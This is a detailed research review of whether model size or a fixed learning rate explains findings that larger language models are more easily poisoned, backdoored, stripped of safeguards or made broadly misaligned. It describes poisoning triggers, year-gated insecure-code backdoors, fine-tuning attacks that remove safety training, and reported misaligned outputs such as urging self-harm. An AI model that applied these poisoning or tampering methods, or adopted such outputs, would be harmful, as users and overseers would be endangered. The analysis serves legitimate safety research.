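Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that larger models are easier to poison, although a second experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. They fine-tuned Google's T5 language model at three sizes (770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters) on large collections of tasks phrased as instructions, which produces a model called Tk-Instruct.

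### Two Tk-Instruct experiments with opposite trends

In the first experiment, the poisoned data trained the models to classify any text containing a chosen phrase, "James Bond", as positive. Wan and colleagues trained on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 examples each, for ten epochs, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every model size. They then tested the models on negative texts containing the phrase, drawn from thirteen datasets not used in training. With 100 mislabeled poisoned examples, the 3B model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. The 11B model did about the same, and Bowen and colleagues give a figure of 40% for the 770M model. Larger models also needed fewer epochs to reach a given error rate.

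The second experiment used poisoned training data meant to make the models fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared. The training set covered 756 tasks, some of them poisoned. Inserting the phrase into held-out tasks lowered the 770M model's average score by 36.9 points and the 11B model's by 25.0, so the largest model was the most robust. The phrase lowered an unpoisoned model's score by about 8 points. However, the loss across repeated runs ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points with 18 poisoned tasks, and from 42.9 to 46.0 with 36. A 12-point gap between two model sizes is therefore convincing only if the comparison used many poisoned tasks.

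Wan and colleagues give no learning rate for the second experiment, but they use the original Tk-Instruct set-up throughout. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) describes that set-up as a constant rate of 10⁻⁵ at every size, with batches of 1,024 examples for the 11B model and 16 for the smaller ones. If Wan and colleagues kept those batches, the 11B model took 1/64 as many steps per epoch, and with an optimizer like Adam each step moved its weights no further. Under the square-root rule that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in pretraining, a batch 64 times as large raises the best rate eightfold, so 10⁻⁵ would have been much lower relative to the best rate for the largest model. O'Neill and colleagues saw almost no effect of batch size on the best fine-tuning rate, so the increase could be far smaller than eightfold. Still, undertraining is a plausible reason for the 11B model's robustness.

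In one test within the first experiment, Wan and colleagues lowered the 3B model's learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. Its error rate on the poisoned phrase fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 8%. This tenfold cut in the learning rate changed the error rate more than a fourfold cut in model size did.

That test gives a rough idea of how much of the size trend the learning rate could explain. Error rates flatten out near 0 and 100%, so log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are easier to work with. On that scale, the tenfold cut lowered the 3B model's result by 3.4. Assuming the effect is spread evenly over the tenfold range, the table shows what the 3B model would have scored at lower rates, both for poison with false labels and for poison with correct labels, which is harder to spot. The correct-label figure at 10⁻⁵ is apparently for the 3B model too.

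| Model and rate | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3B at 10⁻⁵ (measured) | 92.8% | 55.6% |
| 3B at half that rate (estimated) | 82% | 31% |
| 3B at a quarter of that rate (estimated) | 62% | 14% |
| 770M at 10⁻⁵ (measured) | 40% | 24.8% |

The 3B model has about four times as many parameters as the 770M model, so scaling the learning rate by 1/√(parameter count) would halve its rate. Cutting the rate to a quarter goes further than any rule in the earlier sections implies. With false labels, the 3B model stays well ahead even at a quarter of the rate, and its rate would have to be about seven times lower to match the 770M model's result. With correct labels, halving the rate removes most of the gap. The first result therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two sizes, while the second could be mostly an effect of the fixed learning rate. These estimates are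 rough because they rely on a line drawn through two single runs and apply the same slope to both kinds of poison. They also can't separate the 3B model from the 11B model, because both were already near 100%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also found that attacks needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples at several constant rates, varying how many were poisoned and running each setting five times. Two models trained at the same rate could therefore seem to need different amounts of poison if that rate is a different fraction of each model's optimal rate.

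### Twenty-four models at one rate

These mixed findings came from three sizes of a single model and had no error bars. To try to resolve them, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models that had already been safety-trained. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from eight series: two generations of Gemma, Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Qwen 1.5 and 2, and Yi 1.5.

The study used three datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were harmful. Harmful QA mixed ordinary book passages with compliant answers to harmful requests. Sentiment Steering mixed the same passages with hostile commentary on one politician. Code Backdoor mixed safe code with code that contained a security flaw, which appeared only when the prompt gave a particular year. A judge model scored answers to 50 held-out prompts for each of the first two datasets and to 100 coding tasks for the third.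 It used the StrongREJECT score for Harmful QA and similar scores that run from −1 to 1 for the other two.

Bowen and colleagues trained every model with the same settings: AdamW, a starting learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that fell linearly to zero, a batch size of 4, five epochs, and rank-16 LoRA on top of weights rounded to 4 bits. They then regressed the change in score on the logarithm of the parameter count, with a separate baseline for each series and each poisoning rate, so the coefficient reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same series.

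| Dataset | Coefficient after one epoch | After five epochs (standard error) | p-value after five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, a model with ten times as many parameters ends up 0.15 higher on Harmful QA, 0.09 higher on Sentiment Steering and 0.06 higher on Code Backdoor, though the Code Backdoor result is not statistically significant. Bowen and colleagues describe the standard errors as clustered by model in one place and by model series in another. Clustering by series would leave only eight clusters, and standard errors tend to be too small with so few, so the p-values may be somewhat too low. The p-values also don't account for errors that all 24 models share, such as a learning rate that suits some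 sizes better than others.

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Because Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series will tend to look more extreme than it is, they shrank its slope towards those of the other series. After five epochs the corrected slope was −0.063 on Harmful QA and −0.141 on Sentiment Steering, with probabilities of 96% and over 99.9% that the true slope is negative. On Code Backdoor it was −0.011, with a probability of 64%. They suggest that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) may have played a part, or that the 2B version is unusually vulnerable, since it did worse than other models of its size. With Gemma 2 left out, the trend towards greater vulnerability in larger models was significant on all three datasets at every epoch, except on Code Backdoor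 after the first epoch, where it was marginal.

The results after each epoch do not test the effect of the learning rate, because they all come from one run. The rate decreases linearly to zero, so the first epoch accounts for 36% of the total learning rate, the second for 28%, and the last for only 4%. The Harmful QA coefficient rose from 0.037 to 0.062 between the first and second epochs and then barely changed, as expected if most of the training was over by then.

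None of the additional analyses in the appendices varies the learning rate. The discussion of limitations covers LoRA, other kinds of model and other kinds of poisoning. Bowen and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning would probably give similar results to LoRA, partly because LoRA roughly preserves the relative number of trainable parameters across models. With the rank fixed, that is only loosely true. From Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the number of LoRA weights grows about fivefold (twice the width and two and a half times the depth), while the total number of weights grows about ninefold.

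### The trend that the learning rate alone would produce

Under the Thinking Machines rule, the best LoRA rate falls as width increases for Llama but hardly changes for Qwen. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore a noticeably larger fraction of the best rate for the wider Llama model than for the narrower one, but almost the same fraction for the two Qwen models. The table also shows the scores these fractions would produce on the invented curve from the previous section, where model size has no effect of its own.

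| Family and width | Relative learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Score on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4,096 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| Llama, 8,192 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, 4,096 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, 8,192 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Llama 8B and 70B have these two widths and differ about ninefold in parameters. The Llama gap of 0.20 over that range is a slope of about 0.09 per unit of log parameters, steeper than the 0.063 that Bowen and colleagues measured across all series on Harmful QA. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 0.004. The learning rate could therefore produce a trend as steep as the published one within the Llama series and almost none within the Qwen series. The curve is invented, so the comparison between the two families matters more than either number.

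That prediction can be tested, but not from the published tables alone. Bowen and colleagues plot the results for each series but tabulate a slope only for Gemma 2, a family for which Thinking Machines has not calibrated its rule. Anyone with the underlying scores could fit the Llama and Qwen slopes without training another model. If the Qwen slopes were as steep as the Llama slopes, that would be strong evidence against the confound, at least in the form the rule implies. Steeper Llama slopes would be weaker evidence for it, because the families also differ in pretraining and safety training.

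The calculation also assumes that the rule is right. O'Neill and colleagues found a best LoRA rate of about 10⁻³ at every size they tested. If that holds up to 72B, all the models in the study trained at about 5% of their optimum, so a shift in the optimum can't explain any of the trend. But the study would then show only how models of different sizes respond to a rate far below the optimum, and a developer who used a rate near it might see a different pattern.

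If the optimal learning rate falls as models get larger, using a fixed rate would have made the larger Gemma 2 models look more susceptible than they are. They looked less susceptible anyway, so correcting for this would make the inverse trend steeper. The confound could explain the Gemma 2 result only if the optimal rate rose with size in that series.

Bowen and colleagues also tested whether the size trend depends on the poisoning rate, by adding an interaction between model size and poisoning rate to the regression. After one epoch, the trend was weaker at low poisoning rates on both Harmful QA (p = 0.001) and Sentiment Steering (p = 0.018). By the fifth epoch, the interaction had disappeared on Harmful QA and reversed on Sentiment Steering, where the trend was now stronger at low poisoning rates (p = 0.024). They call the analysis exploratory and the evidence mixed. An S-shaped response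 would produce much the same pattern. Early in training, all the models are near the bottom of the curve, where extra poison widens the gap between them. Later, the most heavily poisoned runs approach the maximum, and the gap is widest where there is less poison. The interaction can't be used to determine whether the larger models were further along the curve because of their size or their relative learning rate, since either would produce this pattern.

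Bowen and colleagues suggest that the trend arises because larger models either learn more from each example in general or lose their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. This check would also help with the learning rate confound, because a model trained at a higher fraction of its optimal learning rate should learn harmless material faster too. An equally strong size trend on harmless data would therefore point to general learning speed or the relative learning rate, rather than anything specific to safety.

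### Batch size, quantization and adapter scale

Other parts of the recipe make the relative rates in the table uncertain. Bowen and colleagues report the LoRA rank but not the scale α, which Thinking Machines set to 32. If Bowen and colleagues used 16, this would be like lowering the rate by a factor of between √2 and 2, and the relative rate for Llama 8B would be 0.09 to 0.12 instead of 0.175. The decaying schedule also lowers the relative rates, because it halves the average rate. But under the square-root rule from pretraining, making five passes over the data at the same batch size lowers the best rate by a factor of about 2.2, which raises every relative rate by that factor.

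These adjustments apply about equally to all sizes, so they change the size of the false trend that a fixed learning rate would produce, but not its direction. On the invented curve, the gap between the two Llama widths is 0.20 at the relative rates in the table, 0.18 if both rates are doubled, and 0.10 if both are halved.

The effective batch size may have differed between models. Bowen and colleagues used a batch of 4 on up to four GPUs, and the models needed between 15 and 160 gigabytes of memory. If the software split a large model's layers across the GPUs, the batch stayed at 4 and every model took 6,250 steps. If each GPU handled its own batch of 4, a model on four GPUs had an effective batch of 16 and took about 1,560 steps. The largest models would then have trained for the fewest steps, and the study would have understated how much more readily larger models absorb harmful data.

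Rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits saves memory but degrades the model slightly, and the learning-rate rules don't account for this. The study doesn't measure whether rounding degrades small models more than large ones. If it does, the small models' harmful answers would be less convincing and score lower, which would add to the apparent effect of size.

### A benchmark that tunes every model

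*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) varies the recipe instead of keeping it fixed. The benchmark measures how far someone with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards. It covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, some protected by published defences, and nine kinds of attack, mostly forms of fine-tuning.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. Each trial could use any learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, between 16 and 1,024 steps, a constant or decaying schedule, one of three prompt formats and, for LoRA, a rank from 8 to 64. Hossain and colleagues then kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, had not dropped by more than 10% of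 its original value. The search tuned each model separately over a range that includes all the LoRA optima in the earlier sections, so a shared learning rate can't create a size trend here.

The main results stop at 8B. Hossain and colleagues added preliminary sweeps of two larger models, with 30 trials each.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on harmful data | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
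| LoRA on harmful data | Llama 3 8B: 0.83 | Llama 3 70B: 0.93 |
| A second attack, which also alters the prompts | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

The benchmark paper concludes that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the 8B ones. But the larger model scored higher in two of the three comparisons, and the Llama difference of 0.10 is not small. Over the ninefold difference in parameters, it gives a slope of 0.046, about three-quarters of the slope Bowen and colleagues found on Harmful QA. The benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a real effect of size when learning rates are tuned.

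The comparisons differ in the number of trials and possibly in the amount of training data. The highest of 40 noisy results tends to exceed the highest of 30 by only about an eighth of the standard deviation between trials, so the difference in trial counts hardly matters. The training data may matter more. The sweeps of the larger models used 64 harmful examples, whereas the main benchmark used 1,350, and Hossain and colleagues do not specify which number produced the 8B scores. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. If the 8B scores came from 1,350 examples, the larger models reached theirs with less data, and the table understates the effect of size.

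The smaller models in the benchmark provide a longer series. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over the malicious attacks, graded by a small model that Hossain and colleagues ran alongside the usual judge. The small model gives lower scores than the usual judge, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

| Models | Smallest | | | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned (1B, 3B, 8B) | 0.74 | 0.78 | | 0.76 |
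| Llama, base (1B, 3B, 8B) | 0.57 | 0.70 | | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, post-trained (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3, base (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The instruction-tuned Llama models are the closest match to those in the fixed-rate study, since they have had safety training. Their scores hardly change from 1B to 8B, where a slope of 0.063 would predict a rise of 0.13. The post-trained Qwen3 models dip at 4B but rise by 0.14 overall between 0.6B and 8B, close to the 0.16 that the same slope predicts. A fixed rate should inflate the trend most in the Llama models and matter little in the Qwen3 models, so finding a rise only in Qwen3 when each model has its own settings fits the confound. The evidence is thin, though, because the sizes and attacks differ from those in the fixed-rate study.

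Part of the rise among small models comes from the quality of their answers, not their willingness to comply. With the usual judge, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and the 8B base version 0.84, though they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The small model's answers were less specific and less convincing, which Hossain and colleagues warn could be mistaken for resistance to tampering. The difference amounts to about 0.03 per unit of log parameters, or half the Harmful QA slope in the fixed-rate study, which used the same kind of judge. The difference would account for less of that slope if many answers in the study were still refusals.

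### Why a worst case does not measure speed

Bowen and colleagues claim that larger models pick up harmful behaviour more quickly, but the highest score a search can find is a poor test of that claim. In the benchmark, all the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The maximum StrongREJECT score is 1, so a more susceptible model could not score much higher.

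On the invented curve, the difference between the two models nearly disappears near the ceiling. At a relative rate of 0.3, the more resistant model from the previous section scores 0.16 and the ordinary one 0.40. At a relative rate of 3, the highest either can tolerate, they score 0.77 and 0.79. A search that keeps the most harmful result would report only those last two scores, and the difference between them is well within the noise between runs.

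The attacks in the benchmark are also much stronger than the poisoning in the fixed-rate study. They use only harmful examples and can run for over a thousand steps, whereas Bowen and colleagues mixed at most 100 harmful examples into 5,000. A model that becomes harmful after 25 harmful examples and one that does so only after 500 would both score near the top of the scale.

The 10% limit on lost capability can also distort a size comparison. Without it, the search would select broken models. Under full fine-tuning, the trial that made Qwen3-8B most harmful cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. But the limit affects some models more than others. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, the scores of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B rose more than most. The limit is also harder to apply to weak models, because it is a share of the original accuracy. A small model that starts at 20% can lose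 only 2 percentage points, or about 11 of the 560 questions used. The sampling error on a single score at that level is about 1.7 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but some harmful trials will still fail the limit by chance, making the model look more robust than it is.

A weaker attack leaves more room for models' scores to differ. In their tests of defences, Hossain and colleagues also ran an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, the highest share in the fixed-rate study. Before they tuned the defences, this attack reached 0.56 on Qwen3-8B and 0.39 on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The full-strength attack reached at least 0.82 against both defences in that comparison, whether or not they had been tuned. Hossain and colleagues ran the weaker attack only on 8B models. Running it on models of several sizes,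 with the learning rate tuned for each, would be a much closer test of whether larger models absorb harmful data faster.

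## Model size and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour spreads to topics that the training data never touch, whereas the poisoning studies measure the same harm that researchers put into the data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. Asked questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

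Betley and colleagues also saw hints that model size matters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 300-fold rise in misaligned answers for GPT-4o against a tenfold rise for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and on that basis predicts much larger effects on frontier models than on the 8B Llama in its own experiments. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 differ in more than size. They come from different developers, had different safety training, and were probably fine-tuned at different learning rates, because GPT-4o can only be fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which has its own default.

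### Thirteen models, each with its own learning rate

The broadest evidence for a size trend comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, which they count as 200 billion based on an outside estimate. They trained every open model for 43 steps with the same LoRA set-up (rank 32, α = 64). They set the learning rate separately for each model using "established scaling heuristics", but they don't name the heuristics or list the rates.

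The table gives the gap in average score between the secure-code and insecure-code copies of each model, on a scale of 0 to 10, averaged over the two random seeds. A positive gap means the insecure-code copy was more misaligned.

| Series | Gap at each size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 4B: 0.00; 30B: 0.27; 235B: 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, instruction-tuned | 8B: 0.20; 70B: −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8B: 0.07 (one seed); 70B: 1.53 |
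| GPT-OSS | 20B: −0.97; 120B: 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | base: 1.82; post-trained: 3.74 |
| GPT-4o (about 200B) | 2.38 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap on both seeds, and three other models had a significant gap on one seed.

This comparison did not use one learning rate for all the models, so the simplest learning-rate objection, that a shared rate is too high for the large models and makes them look fragile, doesn't apply. Of the four comparisons described earlier, this is the closest to training each model at its own optimal rate.

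Schreiber and Goldstein's heuristic for setting the learning rate can miss the optimum in either direction. If they scaled the rate by 1/√(parameter count), as one of Thinking Machines' functions does for full fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.1 got a rate about 13 times lower than Qwen3-4B. If the optimum hardly changes with size, as O'Neill and colleagues found, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was also about 13 times lower relative to its optimum. It still became the most misaligned model, so the published trend would understate how much misalignment increases with size. If the heuristic instead lowered the rate less than the optimum falls with size, the trend would overstate the increase.

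The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was probably not severely undertrained. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps and measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code each model had acquired. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of that skill on one seed and all of it on the other, with most of the run remaining. Misalignment appeared only after that. The learning rate therefore looks adequate or even high for this model, so any error in the size trend is more likely to be an overestimate.

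The same checkpoints also suggest that something other than model size or learning rate matters. For each run that ended up misaligned, the table lists the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code copy was not significantly worse than the secure-code copy.

| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of final task skill at that step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, two seeds | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
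| DeepSeek-V3.1 base, one seed | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, two seeds | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base, one seed | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B base, one seed | 32 | 100% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same number of parameters, so a size-based heuristic would give them the same learning rate. But one became misaligned after step 8 and the other after step 36, and the final gap was twice as large in the post-trained model. Post-training can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size.

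### How much of the correlation comes from the largest models

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that models above 200 billion parameters drive the correlation. Calculated from their published gaps, the correlation between the gap and the logarithm of size is about 0.34 among the nine models of 120 billion parameters or fewer, which is far from significant for so few models. (The same calculation on all 13 models gives 0.75 rather than their 0.67, so it does not reproduce their method exactly.) The trend therefore depends on the four larger models: two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, one Qwen model, and GPT-4o, whose size is an estimate and whose learning rate OpenAI set.

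These four are not independent evidence about size. Two are nearly the same model, and the three open ones are mixtures of experts. Schreiber and Goldstein count all their weights, reasoning that the full set may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. Counting only the weights active on each token would make the largest models much smaller and could put the dense Llama 70B models at the top of the size range. One of those Llama models had a gap of 1.53 and the other had none. Learning-rate heuristics are also less reliable for mixtures of experts, because they come mostly from sweeps on dense models.

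The problem appears within the Llama family, where the gap grew by about 1.5 from 8B to 70B in the base models but did not grow in the instruction-tuned ones. Qwen3 is the only series with three sizes of the same type. Its gap rises steadily with size, though the increase from 4B to 30B is within the variation between seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on the 12 open models with reckless medical advice in place of insecure code. The correlation rose to 0.90, and it was 0.72 for the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For code, they suggest a size threshold, since no model below 70 billion parameters was misaligned on both seeds. With medical advice, all 12 models had a significant gap, including the one with 4 billion parameters, so size affected only how misaligned a model became.

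However, the medical data overlap with the test, which includes questions about harm and human safety. On average, the gap became significant after 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no run kept 90% of the fall without a significant gap. The medical result may therefore depend more on how quickly a model learns the training material than on how far it generalizes from it. Bowen and colleagues' poisoning trend is ambiguous in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein publish the medical correlation but not each model's gap, so readers can't repeat the check on the smaller models.

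### Lowering the learning rate on GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o early. Instead, they lowered its learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate.

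The starting figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o's gap on the same benchmark is 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 on a ten-point scale if the percentages are rescaled scores. Schreiber and Goldstein do not explain the discrepancy. If the gap started at 1.34, the reduction would be 58%, which is still large.

In the test, a 33-fold cut in the learning rate produced a reduction of 1.82 points, or about 1.2 points per tenfold change if the effect is spread evenly over the range. A heuristic that set a model's rate three times too high would then add about 0.6 points to its gap, which is half of the gap for Qwen3-235B but only 15% of the gap for DeepSeek-V3.1. So a plausible error in the heuristics could account for much of the evidence from Qwen but very little of the evidence from DeepSeek. This estimate assumes that the other models respond to the rate as GPT-4o does,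 and it would be too low if the response is S-shaped and the error falls on the steep part.

Models that learn a task equally well can differ in how misaligned they become. The two GPT-4o runs wrote insecure code almost equally well, yet one showed more than four times as much misalignment as the other. A researcher who compared a small and a large model at the same task performance could find a difference this large even if size had no effect.

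Matching models on training loss may be better than matching them on task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out that many claims about which training data cause the most misalignment overlook settings such as the learning rate. Across several models and datasets, they found that misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using learning-rate schedules that either fell smoothly or rose and fell in cycles, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment. The largest such advantage was small, and it shrank as they collected more answers per run.

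This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o result, where a lower learning rate removed most of the misalignment with almost no drop in task performance. The results are consistent if loss keeps falling after task performance levels off. A model that already writes insecure code in nearly every answer can still learn to assign higher probability to each token, and this extra training would lower the loss and raise misalignment while barely changing the task score. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the same sequence in DeepSeek-V3.1, but they did not publish GPT-4o's training loss, so this explanation remains a guess.

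Even then, Zhang and colleagues ran the schedule comparison on only one model, and matching the loss across sizes has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Studies that used one rate for every size

Much of the other work on emergent misalignment is based on a recipe by Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which later papers cite for showing the effect across model families and sizes. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists its settings as LoRA at rank 32 with α = 64, one epoch, and a single learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with no adjustment for size. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* copies the recipe, including the rate, so that its results are comparable with earlier ones. Copying the recipe makes sense for comparing datasets on one model, but it also applies the same learning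 rate to models of other sizes.

The learning rate of 10⁻⁵ has a larger effect here than it would with ordinary scaling, because the recipe uses rank-stabilized scaling, which multiplies the added part BA by α/√r instead of α/r. At rank 32 and α = 64, the multiplier is 11.3 instead of 2. By the arithmetic for the first steps of a LoRA run, this is equivalent to an ordinary run with α = 32 and a learning rate between 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. That is still only 3 to 11% of the best rate that O'Neill and colleagues found at α = 32.

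Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied nearly the same recipe to eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and 13 datasets, from insecure code to incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on about 400 test items each, and left out items on the subject of the training data. For each kind, the shift is

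(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The table gives the average over all datasets and behaviours, together with the change in the share of answers that were coherent.

| Model | Average shift | Change in coherent share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −0.167 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | −0.142 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −0.265 |
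| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −0.129 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −0.230 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −0.111 |

Domingues and colleagues conclude that susceptibility has no clear relationship with size, and the correlation between the shift and the logarithm of size in this table is about −0.15. They added two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to compare models within a family. The two Gemma models shifted by the same amount, and the smaller Qwen model shifted 0.04 more than the larger one. They trained each model only once per dataset, so the Qwen difference could be noise.

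The shared learning rate is unlikely to be hiding a size effect in the Qwen3 pair. The 32B model is only 1.25 times as wide as the 8B one, and Thinking Machines' rule for Qwen puts their best rates within 2% of each other. If the best rate falls with size, sharing one rate would have made the 32B model look more susceptible, but it looked slightly less so. The shared rate could have hidden an effect only if the best rate rises with size.

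The coherence figures support the same conclusion. If a shared learning rate were too high for the larger models, they should have lost more coherence, but in both pairs the smaller model lost more, and Qwen3 8B lost twice as much as Qwen3 32B. That may only mean that small models are easier to damage. The lost coherence also affects the comparison, because Domingues and colleagues drop incoherent answers, so the shift for Qwen3 8B is measured on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

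Qwen3.8 27B, at the bottom of the range, hardly changed on any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture is the reason. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 48 mix information between tokens through state-space parts that LoRA did not change. The learning rate, rank and α were the same as for the other models, but fine-tuning reached less of the network. For a similar reason, Domingues and colleagues left out mixtures of experts, where LoRA works on many separate expert blocks. Their set of models therefore includes none like those that produced the correlation Schreiber and Goldstein found, and it stops at 70 billion parameters. Both studies found no reliable trend on average below that size.

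The two studies disagree about Llama 3.3 70B, however. It has the second-largest shift in the table, but Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant extra misalignment after training it on insecure code. The datasets probably explain most of this difference, since insecure code is a weak trigger. Averaged over the eight models, it changed only some of the behaviours that Domingues and colleagues tested, and it produced no misaligned answers on the eight original questions. The learning rate may also play a part. By the Thinking Machines rule for Llama, 10⁻⁵ under the rank-stabilized recipe is between 20 and 67% of the 70B model's best rate, compared with 7 to 24% for the 8B Qwen model. Without a smaller Llama trained on the same data, there is no way to tell whether the learning rate contributed.

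Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, studied models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.63 between model size and Dickson's metric (p = 0.07), which implies about nine models. They also report a statistical power of 49%, so the study had about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. They say that Dickson's metric runs in the opposite direction to theirs and that larger models were therefore less misaligned. That is right if the metric rises with misalignment, but if it rises with alignment, the negative correlation would mean that larger models were more misaligned. Either way, the correlation is not statistically significant, and all the models had low rates of misalignment.

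### Different doses in different papers

Comparing model sizes across papers is riskier than comparing them within one. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with rank-32 LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in the Turner recipe. If their 14B model turned out more misaligned than a 32B model trained at 10⁻⁵, it would look more susceptible mainly because of its higher learning rate.

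To produce misaligned models for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models of 7 to 20 billion parameters for two epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and 70B models at lower rates for longer, up to seven epochs for emergent misalignment. They were studying what later training does to a misaligned model, so they needed every model to start out misaligned and excluded runs in which it did not. Their models would be unsuitable for a size comparison, because the training settings compensate for some of the differences between sizes and the exclusions remove the models that did not become misaligned.

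### The disagreement over Qwen3

*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, reports the clearest difference between sizes within one model family. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, fine-tuning on bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned in about 42% of answers and Qwen3-8B in 0 to 9%, while fine-tuning on insecure code had no effect on the 32B model.

A shared learning rate is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Under the steepest rule in the earlier sections, 1/√(parameter count), the 32B model's best rate is half the 8B model's, so a shared rate would double the 32B model's rate relative to its best. On the invented curve from the worked example, doubling the relative rate raises a score of 9% to about 27%, not 42%, though a steeper curve could explain more of the gap. If the best rate does not change with model size, or follows the rule for Qwen,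 a shared rate would explain almost none of the gap.

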